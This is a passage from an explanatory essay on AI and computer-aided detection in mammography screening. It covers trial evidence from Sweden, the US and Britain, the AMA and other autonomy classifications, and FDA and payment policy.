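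The researchers were more impressed by the negative predictive value, the share of women with a negative result who do not have cancer. It is a weak test when cancer is this rare, because a program that called every mammogram negative would score about 99.4%. The low-risk category is more informative, since it held 58.2% of the digital mammograms and only 6% of the cancers, about nine of the 150. The researchers concluded that radiologists can likely trust a low-risk result in a programme that screens women every year. Rating nine cancers low-risk would do little harm if radiologists still found most of them, but the study can't show whether they would, because no radiologist in it saw the AI's result before deciding.

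The study's main limitation as a guide to practice is that it measured the software alone, at one centre and with mammography machines from one manufacturer. The researchers also did not check whether the AI had marked the right place, so it may have been credited with finding a cancer when it had flagged a harmless spot. But the registry counted cancers for only one year, which favours the radiologists, as in Denmark. Neither problem is likely to explain most of the nearly 11,000 false positives.

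The same version of the software did well in Sweden partly because false alarms have different consequences there. In MASAI, a high score on a healthy woman's mammogram meant that a second radiologist also read it and could clear her. In American clinics, usually no second radiologist reads the mammogram. A doctor who reads 50 mammograms a day would see about 21 with an intermediate or elevated result, and would find a cancer about once every four days.

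The argument needs prospective American results, but most of the American evidence so far is retrospective. In November 2026, Hologic, which once sold ImageChecker, announced a study of its current AI on 7,500 past tomosynthesis examinations, 600 of them with cancer. The 20% of examinations with the highest scores included 62% of the cancers. The aim was to let radiologists read the most suspicious examinations first, while the woman may still be in the clinic for further tests. That could shorten the wait for a diagnosis, but the result doesn't show whether radiologists find more cancers.

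The study most likely to answer the question for the United States is PRISM, the Pragmatic Randomized Trial of Artificial Intelligence for Screening Mammography. UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence* calls it the first large randomised trial of AI in American breast screening. It will use Transpara on hundreds of thousands of mammograms in five states. Joann Elmore, who has written critically about CAD since the Pittsburgh study, leads it with the biostatistician Diana Miglioretti. Their protocol, Elmore and Miglioretti (2025), *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance*, compares detection and recall rates with and without AI, which nobody did on this scale for CAD. Miglioretti told UC Davis Health, for its profile *Diana Miglioretti*, that the goal is to see how effective AI could be as a "co-pilot",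 not to replace radiologists.

If PRISM finds a clear rise in invasive cancers with few extra recalls, it will show that the newer software does not repeat CAD's pattern even when it is used as CAD was. A rise in overall detection would be less conclusive, because the extra cancers could again be DCIS or the rise could fade after the first round of screening.

### Cancers that AI flags in hindsight

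Supporters of newer AI often point to interval cancers that it flags on earlier mammograms. According to UCLA Health, a UCLA-led review published in the *Journal of Breast Imaging* on 18 August 2026 found that estimates of the share of these cancers that AI flagged ranged from about 5% to 78%. The reviewers described these figures as potential detection, not proven reductions in interval cancers.

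One reason the range is so wide is that researchers count different things, and the same mammograms can yield very different percentages. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* includes 18 interval cancers in women who had had breast surgery or had biopsy markers in the breast. The AI gave one of the 18 mammograms an elevated score (6%) and ten either an elevated or an intermediate score (56%). It marked the actual site of the cancer in only three (17%), because the other seven of its ten positive results pointed to a different part of the breast.

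A positive result in the wrong place is of little use because the radiologist would examine a harmless spot and clear it. The problem is not confined to women with previous surgery. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, AI marked the right site in 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong one in another 11. Radiologists who later reviewed the 46 mammograms judged that 19 had shown no sign of cancer, so no reader could have found those from the image alone.

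The share of cancers flagged also means little without the share of healthy women flagged. At its lower threshold, the American study's AI flagged 41.8% of the women. Software that picked women at random at that rate would flag about 42% of the interval cancers. In the Danish study, the AI flagged a smaller share of the interval cancers, 21%, but the result is more impressive because it flagged only about 3% of the women.

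A correct mark helps only if the radiologist acts on it. Radiologists ignored many of the old software's correct marks, and running AI on old images without a radiologist does not show how often they would ignore correct marks from the AI. Estimates from old films also supported the approval of CAD, but studies of routine practice did not confirm them.

Some studies in the review used AI to look for risk before any cancer was visible. In one, among women who later had an interval cancer, AI gave its highest scores to 23.1% three screening rounds before the diagnosis and to 39.4% at the last round before it. The reviewers pointed out that nobody yet knows what a doctor should do about a high score on a mammogram that looks normal. Extra scans might find some cancers earlier but would also lead to more false alarms and unnecessary procedures.

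### The British trial

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), a trial several times the size of MASAI, began in England in November 2026. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* puts expected enrolment at nearly 700,000 women, and the trial's registration gives 660,000. The first women joined in Cambridge, and about 30 screening centres will eventually take part. Britain is short of specialists to read mammograms. The president of the Royal College of Radiologists told LBC, in *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, that more than a fifth of its breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030.

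The ISRCTN registration *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025) describes three ways of reading mammograms. Each centre will use all three, choosing one at random for each day's clinic.

- Two specialists read each mammogram without AI, as now.
- One specialist reads the mammogram, and AI then takes the place of the second reader to look for cancers that the specialist missed.
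- AI scores the mammogram first, and the specialists can see the result. One specialist reads the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

If the readers disagree about a recall, another specialist or a panel decides. A mammogram with a very high AI score always goes to that stage. This corrects a weakness in CAD, where the radiologist who had overlooked a spot also judged the software's mark on it.

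With about 220,000 women in each group, the trial is large enough to settle whether AI changes the detection rate by a useful amount. The team will count one extra cancer per 1,000 women as meaningful, a figure it took from MASAI, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. A difference of one cancer per 1,000 would be about 220 women, well beyond what chance usually produces in groups this large.

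The design can also separate the effect of how the software is used from the effect of the detector itself better than MASAI could. The same software will replace a reader on some days and sort mammograms on others, so any difference between those two groups must come mostly from how the centre used it. Comparing detectors will be harder because only seven or eight centres will use each one. LBC reports that the team has tested four AI systems, and each centre will receive one of them at random. Towards the end, the team will also run the participating systems on stored mammograms from the trial. That will rank them as detectors but will not show how much each one helps radiologists.

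EDITH has no group in which one specialist reads without AI, so it can't directly measure whether AI helps a single reader. A good result would show that one reader with AI can match or beat two readers, as MASAI suggests. American clinics would still have to infer from this that AI helps their readers, who work alone and recall far more women.

The first analysis will also come before the team has counted interval cancers. A higher detection rate could then mean earlier diagnosis of dangerous cancers, more diagnoses of harmless ones, or both. The later analysis should help distinguish these possibilities, because the team plans to follow the women for more than three years or through their next screening round. If AI mostly leads to earlier diagnosis, women screened with it should have fewer interval cancers and fewer cancers at the next screen.

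A fall in interval cancers may still be hard to confirm. At the Swedish rate without AI, each group would have about 390 interval cancers, and an observed fall of 12% would have a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. British women are screened every three years, so more interval cancers should appear and the margin should be narrower. The last women would join in November 2028 under the registered timetable, so the full results would come at the end of 2031 at the earliest, and recruitment started about six months late.

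## What the history shows about the lowest level of autonomy scales

People who rank medical software by how much it decides without a clinician often treat the assistive level as the safest, because a doctor makes every decision. CAD is the longest test of that idea in ordinary clinics. Its record suggests that a radiologist's own reading limits the harm weak software can do, but it also shows that radiologists cannot be relied on to remove the software's errors.

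### Where the scales put CAD

One definition of the assistive level comes from the Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes that American doctors use for billing. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes, and an appendix to them sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous classes. The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) classed software as assistive when it "detects clinically relevant data without analysis or generated conclusions". The AMA's coding panel revised the classes in May 2026, and the AMA's current *CPT Appendix S* defines them by the software's output.

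| Class | What the software produces | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, with no score, index or classification and no interpretation | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score or category, that contributes to the patient's care | Uses the measure in their own assessment |
| Autonomous, level I | A recommended diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects it |
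| Autonomous, level II | A recommendation that takes effect unless someone stops it | Has a reasonable chance to stop it |
| Autonomous, level III | An action that the software starts itself | Oversees the results and can intervene |

ImageChecker showed symbols over suspicious spots and gave no score, so it was assistive. It did not fit the 2025 wording well, because it measured more than a dozen features of each calcification cluster, which most people would call analysis. The 2026 wording avoids that problem because it does not depend on what happens inside the program. The version Gilbert's team tested is harder to classify, because it drew larger marks where it rated cancer as more likely. Mark size is a crude score, but the AMA allows assistive output to include phrases such as "likelihood of". According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*,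 applicants and reviewers had asked for a clearer boundary between these two classes in particular.

Some newer mammography products probably no longer belong to the assistive class. Transpara, the software in the Swedish MASAI trial, gives each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, and the AMA counts a score as an augmentative output. People still call such products assistive because a radiologist makes the final decision.

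*Defining autonomy in medical AI* (Bitterman and colleagues, 2020) proposed a risk-based scale modelled on the levels of automation for cars. Bitterman and colleagues ask who watches for medical events and responds to them, who is available as a backup, and how narrow the setting is. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists the scale's five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. CAD fits data presentation because it shows spots to the radiologist, who interprets them. Transpara's score is closer to clinical decision support.

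### The argument that this level is the safest

A published version of the argument appears in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026). This scale puts software that marks dental X-rays at the assistive level and rates its relative risk "very low", one step above reading the X-ray with no software. At that level the clinician is solely responsible and the software cannot carry out any action. With its steps written out, the argument is:

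1. The software cannot act alone.
2. A clinician sees every case.
3. The clinician discards wrong output.
4. So the software's errors do not reach patients.

CAD's history supports the claim that the software cannot act alone, but only because engineers built it that way. ImageChecker could not recall a woman or send her home. The claim leaves out that software can change what a radiologist does without taking any action itself.

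The history mostly supports the claim that a clinician sees every case, since a radiologist was responsible for every mammogram in the large American studies. But the argument depends on the radiologist examining the whole mammogram, and a consultant described some who looked only at the places the software had marked. Nobody knows how common this was, because the researchers had no record of how each radiologist used the marks.

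The evidence against the claim that clinicians discard wrong output is stronger. Radiologists dismissed nearly all false marks, but there were so many that even a tiny failure rate mattered. At two false marks per woman, 1,000 healthy women would have 2,000, and a radiologist who dismissed 99.5% of them would still act on ten. If each of those led to a recall, ten more healthy women would come back for tests, about the increase that Fenton's team estimated in 2011.

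When the software leaves a cancer unmarked, the radiologist has no output to discard and must find the cancer without help. In several experiments, readers found fewer of these cancers with the software than without it, so being able to discard the software's output does not protect patients from the errors that matter most to them.

The conclusion that errors do not reach patients is therefore wrong about false alarms in the film era, when CAD probably caused extra recalls. The conclusion is doubtful for missed cancers. The experiments show how the software could cause a miss, but the large studies of routine practice did not establish that this happened often enough to lower sensitivity.

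The argument that the assistive level is safe also gives no reason to expect that level to be useful. The argument works best for a radiologist who ignores the software, and that radiologist discards the correct marks along with the wrong ones. Nishikawa's readers ignored 71% of the correct marks on cancers that someone had already missed, so they were fairly well protected from the software but got little benefit from it.

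One assumption behind the word "safest" is that more errors would reach patients at higher levels. CAD's history does not test this assumption, because the four steps describe only the lowest level. To compare levels, researchers would need results for similar software with and without a clinician's review.

### Who decides, and what changes the decision

An autonomy level specifies who makes the final decision, but not how the software affects that decision or how clinicians use the software when they don't follow its instructions.

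Suppose three radiologists use the same CAD program. The first reads each mammogram alone and then checks the marks. The second looks only at the marked places. The third reads the whole mammogram but drops a doubtful finding if the software has not marked it. The software is assistive in every case because all three radiologists make the final decision. But it determines which parts of the breast the second radiologist examines and which doubtful findings the third one drops.

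In the earlier invented example of 100 cancers, a radiologist working alone found 80. With the program at the same level of autonomy throughout, that number rose to about 85, stayed at 80 or fell to 77, depending on how the radiologist used the marks.

The scales classify software by its intended use, which Bitterman and colleagues define as how the developer means people to apply it. The AMA's panel considers the output's role in clinical care, but it does so when someone applies for a billing code, often before many clinics have the product. If radiologists later use the software differently, its level stays the same.

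*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots and AI in medicine, recommends reporting autonomy along four dimensions instead of giving one label. They are:

- what the robot can sense, plan or do;
- what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain;
- how far the work can proceed without human input;
- who sets goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and answers for the result.

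This would describe MASAI better than a single level does, because the trial's software both chose how many radiologists read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. It would not distinguish between the three radiologists in the example, who differ only in how they respond to the same marks. To learn how a clinician responds, researchers must compare the clinician's decisions with and without the software.

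Bitterman and colleagues wrote that tests on prepared data are insufficient even at the lowest level of autonomy, because software must work with very different users. They added that automation might reduce clinicians' attention, and they advised testing new software as an assistive tool before evaluating it as an autonomous one.

That advice is a sensible precaution, but CAD shows that a trial of assistive software measures the radiologist and the software together. In the study by Cole's team, radiologists rarely changed their decisions after seeing the software's marks. Almost any program would look harmless in a trial with readers like these. A good record at the assistive level is therefore weak evidence that the software could decide safely by itself, unless the researchers also score its output separately.

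The level of autonomy also affects who is liable. Bitterman and colleagues argued that the clinician should be liable when the software is assistive, because the clinician makes the judgement. *When Doctors and AI Interact* examines the idea that responsibility should pass from the doctor to the designer as automation increases, and warns that autonomy is hard to define when many people have shaped an algorithm. Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee, whose editorial *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2022) draws lessons from CAD, asked for national legislation on liability because they feared long lawsuits with many parties over each missed cancer. The CAD experiments complicate the rule that the clinician is liable, because they suggest that a missing mark can make a radiologist less likely to recall a woman with cancer. If so, the manufacturer's error contributed to the miss even though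 the radiologist made the final decision.

### What human review did prevent

The strongest evidence for the assistive level is the number of cancers that radiologists found and the software did not. In the 2006 study by Morton and colleagues, radiologists using CAD found 113 cancers, 27 of which the software had not marked. If the software had cleared every mammogram it left unmarked, as many as 24% of the cancers could have been missed. The true number would be lower, because some of those mammograms probably had a false mark elsewhere and a radiologist would still have read them.

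The software missed a smaller share of cancers in other samples. In the films Gilbert's team used, it missed about 6% of the 85 cancers that British readers had originally found, at a setting that produced many false marks. Even 6% is a lot for a screening programme to miss. Software this weak could not safely have dismissed cases, and keeping it at the assistive level prevented that harm. But the radiologists in the 2006 study read each mammogram before seeing the marks and kept their original findings, so the study cannot show how many of the 27 cancers radiologists would have found in ordinary use.

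The large studies of routine practice also show no clear loss of sensitivity, and the worst result, for Lehman's 107 radiologists, depends on about 15 cancers. If radiologists had regularly overlooked a large share of cancers because the software had not marked them, these data should show it.

However, the data cannot rule out a moderate loss of sensitivity. At the lower end of the confidence interval in Lehman's study, sensitivity would fall from 87.3% to about 80.5%. The study does not prove that the assistive level is safe or that CAD caused missed cancers.

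The two kinds of error also differ in seriousness. A radiologist who acts on a false mark usually orders more imaging, which generally shows that the woman is healthy. If autonomous software clears a woman with cancer, nobody looks at her mammogram again until she finds a lump or comes back for her next screen. This is a good reason to expect weak software to do more serious harm at a higher level of autonomy, though it is based on how screening works, not on CAD's history.

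None of these studies let CAD clear or recall women by itself, so the history does not compare levels of autonomy. MASAI does not provide that comparison either, because radiologists still read every mammogram. Its software influenced the workflow more than CAD did, and the trial found higher sensitivity with the same specificity, but the software was also a much better detector. The result shows that software with a more influential role need not do worse than CAD did, but not that the role itself is safer.

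### Testing the radiologist and the software together

Elmore and Lee drew their lessons to keep newer AI from repeating CAD's history. In *Why CAD Failed in Mammography* (2018), the Philadelphia radiologists Ajay Kohli and Saurabh Jha had already treated that history as a failure and sought to explain it. "Failed" is a fair word if it means that CAD did not clearly improve accuracy in routine practice. Lee went further in UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI’s benefit*, saying that CAD "increased false positives and benign biopsies at the population level". That matches the studies of film mammograms, but Lehman's study of digital ones found no detectable rise in false positives. The policy lessons hold whether or not false positives rose, because a paid product should have a proven benefit.

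Elmore and Lee wrote that researchers do not know how much different kinds of computer cues, shown at different times, influence doctors. AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* reports that they want developers to compare ways of presenting the output, and researchers to test AI prospectively in the routine workflow. Their opponents in the dispute over CAD would probably agree. Nishikawa, who defended the old software for years, and Kyongtae Bae argued for designing the interaction between doctors and software better in *Importance of Better Human-Computer Interaction in the Era of Deep Learning* (2017), using mammography CAD as their example.

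American rules already require part of this. According to the American College of Radiology, devices that detect or diagnose disease on images essentially share the condition of "improved reader performance". The FDA commonly recommends that manufacturers demonstrate this improvement with a multi-reader study, in which several radiologists interpret the same cases with and without the software, but the rules do not explicitly require one. Such a study is better evidence than the estimate from old films that supported the FDA's figure of "almost 88" cancers in 100, because it measures how radiologists use the software's marks.

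Lee objects that reader studies are unlike screening. In his example, about 100 of a study's 240 mammograms would show cancer, whereas he would expect about one among 240 ordinary screening mammograms.

This changes how likely a marked mammogram is to show cancer. If radiologists read Lee's set with ImageChecker 9.1 at its strictest setting, where it marked 88% of cancer cases and about 52% of normal ones, it would mark 88 of the 100 mammograms with cancer and about 72 of the 140 without, so 55% of the marked mammograms would show cancer. In a clinic with five cancers per 1,000 women, fewer than 1% of them would. Radiologists in the study have good reason to take each mark seriously, but those in a clinic soon learn that nearly all marks are false, so better performance in the study may not last in the clinic.

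An average result can also hide harm, as the reanalysis by Alberdi's team suggested. The FDA could ask manufacturers to report reader performance separately for cases the software got right and cases it got wrong. It could also ask that test sets include enough cancers that the software misses, since there may be very few of them if the detector is good.

Lee called FDA approval "a very low bar" for AI software because the agency is not set up to check effectiveness across a population. Elmore and Lee also noted that a manufacturer can get clearance by showing that its product is no worse than existing technology such as CAD. This standard is weak when the existing technology had no clear benefit in practice.

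A regulator cannot require a population trial for every device. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Even an efficient paired trial of a mammography product might need 60,000 women. It seems more practical for the FDA to keep requiring reader studies, and for insurers to ask for trials of the few products that would be used on millions of healthy people.

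### Paying for outcomes

Elmore and Lee wanted insurers to pay for AI only if it improves patients' outcomes. In mammography, they wanted it to detect more invasive cancers with a poor outlook and reduce the number of interval cancers. Researchers would measure both in large screening populations linked to cancer registries, and check that the results hold for different groups of women. In 2015, Lehman's team had drawn a narrower lesson from their own results, writing that CAD did not seem to warrant any payment beyond the one for the mammogram itself, according to HealthManagement.org's *CAD Plus Digital Mammography No Better than Radiologist Alone*.

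Lee acknowledged that after a five-year study the algorithm might be out of date before the results were ready to publish. If the software works, waiting also delays diagnoses. MASAI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at the first screening with AI. If an American clinic that screens 10,000 women a year saw the same gain, a year's delay would mean later diagnoses for about 14 women, although some of those cancers might never have harmed them. But Elmore argued, in a comment on an article by the cardiologist Eric Topol, that adopting AI widely before rigorous evaluation risks repeating the mistakes of the CAD era.

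Elmore and Lee proposed a compromise called coverage with evidence development, in which an insurer pays for a product while researchers collect data on it, and periodically reviews the results. This would let women benefit from good software without a long wait. But it depends on the insurer being willing to stop paying, and CAD is a discouraging precedent. Medicare kept paying for CAD for about a decade after Fenton's first study, and for more than two years after Lehman's.

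The current American billing system has some of the same features, but it does not tie payment to results. By mid-2026 the AMA's panel had accepted 43 codes that use its software classes, up from one in 2021. Most new AI services get a temporary Category III code, which lets clinics and researchers collect data on use and outcomes. To get a permanent code, a service needs peer-reviewed evidence that it is safe and effective. This is much better than the start of CAD payment, when Congress wrote the fee into law before any study of routine practice existed. But a temporary code does not oblige anyone to run a study, and each insurer decides whether to pay.

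The AMA asks less of assistive software than of the classes above it. Its 2026 definition says that assistive output improves the accuracy, precision or consistency of doctors' work, but the appendix does not say how an applicant should show this. For augmentative software, the AMA requires documentation that the output contributes to patient management, and proof that a novel measure affects that management. This difference makes sense if assistive software can do little harm. The history of CAD suggests that the AMA should also require proof of benefit for assistive software, because large studies tested CAD for improved performance and found none. The evidence for a permanent code may fill this gap later, after clinics have bought the product.

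In July 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's software that finds suspicious areas on breast ultrasound images, describes them and drafts the radiologist's report (DeepHealth, 2026). The company cited a study with 16 radiologists in which sensitivity improved by 8% and reading time fell by 37%. Customers can seek payment under an existing Category III code. RadNet, DeepHealth's parent company, planned to install the software across its own imaging centres by the end of that year and estimated that more than 700,000 examinations a year might qualify for payment.

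The evidence is already better than R2's was in 1998 because the study measured radiologists using the software. RadNet also says it validated the product in live clinics under research protocols. But these are RadNet's claims about its own product, and it could earn money both by selling the software and by billing for its use. The product also spans more than one of the AMA's categories. Pointing to a suspicious area is assistive, but classifying its shape and margin is closer to augmentative, and drafting an impression goes further, even though the radiologist controls the final assessment.

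### Studying products after approval

Elmore and Lee also asked the FDA to keep evaluating AI after clearance. One way would be to regularly test each algorithm on newly collected images that represent current patients and equipment. Like the hospital tests that Clauser proposed, these tests would show whether an algorithm's performance had declined, but not whether radiologists had come to rely on it too much.

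In October 2025 the firm Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA to relax its review of radiology software in exchange for more monitoring. Most such products reach the market through a 510(k) notification, which shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The petition covered software that detects or diagnoses disease on images and software that sorts urgent cases, including what the FDA calls medical image analysers. According to the ACR, a manufacturer with one cleared product of a given type could have launched similar ones without a notification if it monitored their performance in real use.

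The FDA refused the exemption in a letter dated 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* gives the agency's reasons as variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after approval. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had raised the concern that the exemption would let entirely new products, including ones with a novel design, reach clinics without review. It added that few prospective trials exist and that developers have trained most imaging models only on past data.

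The refusal is consistent with Elmore and Lee's advice, since they wanted monitoring in addition to review. CAD's history is also a reason for caution about monitoring by manufacturers. Researchers needed years of registry records, which let them link mammograms to later cancer diagnoses, to learn how CAD performed. A manufacturer that checked only how often its software marked known cancers would have concluded that CAD worked well. But the refusal kept the existing system without adding the longer follow-up that Elmore and Lee asked for.

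Four months later the FDA released a discussion paper on another group of products, devices that use generative AI, which can produce open-ended and variable output. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and depend more on monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is not a policy. The paper also does not cover simple marking software like ImageChecker.

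The paper suggests judging risk on two axes, the device's degree of autonomy and the harm that incorrect output could cause. The second axis improves on a scale of autonomy alone, because software that only points something out can still do serious harm if it points to the wrong place. Experience with CAD suggests also measuring how far users follow the output, since two equally accurate programs could do different amounts of harm if radiologists trusted one more than the other. The FDA is already asking a version of this question about software for patients, namely whether a reminder to "talk to your doctor" makes advice any less directive.
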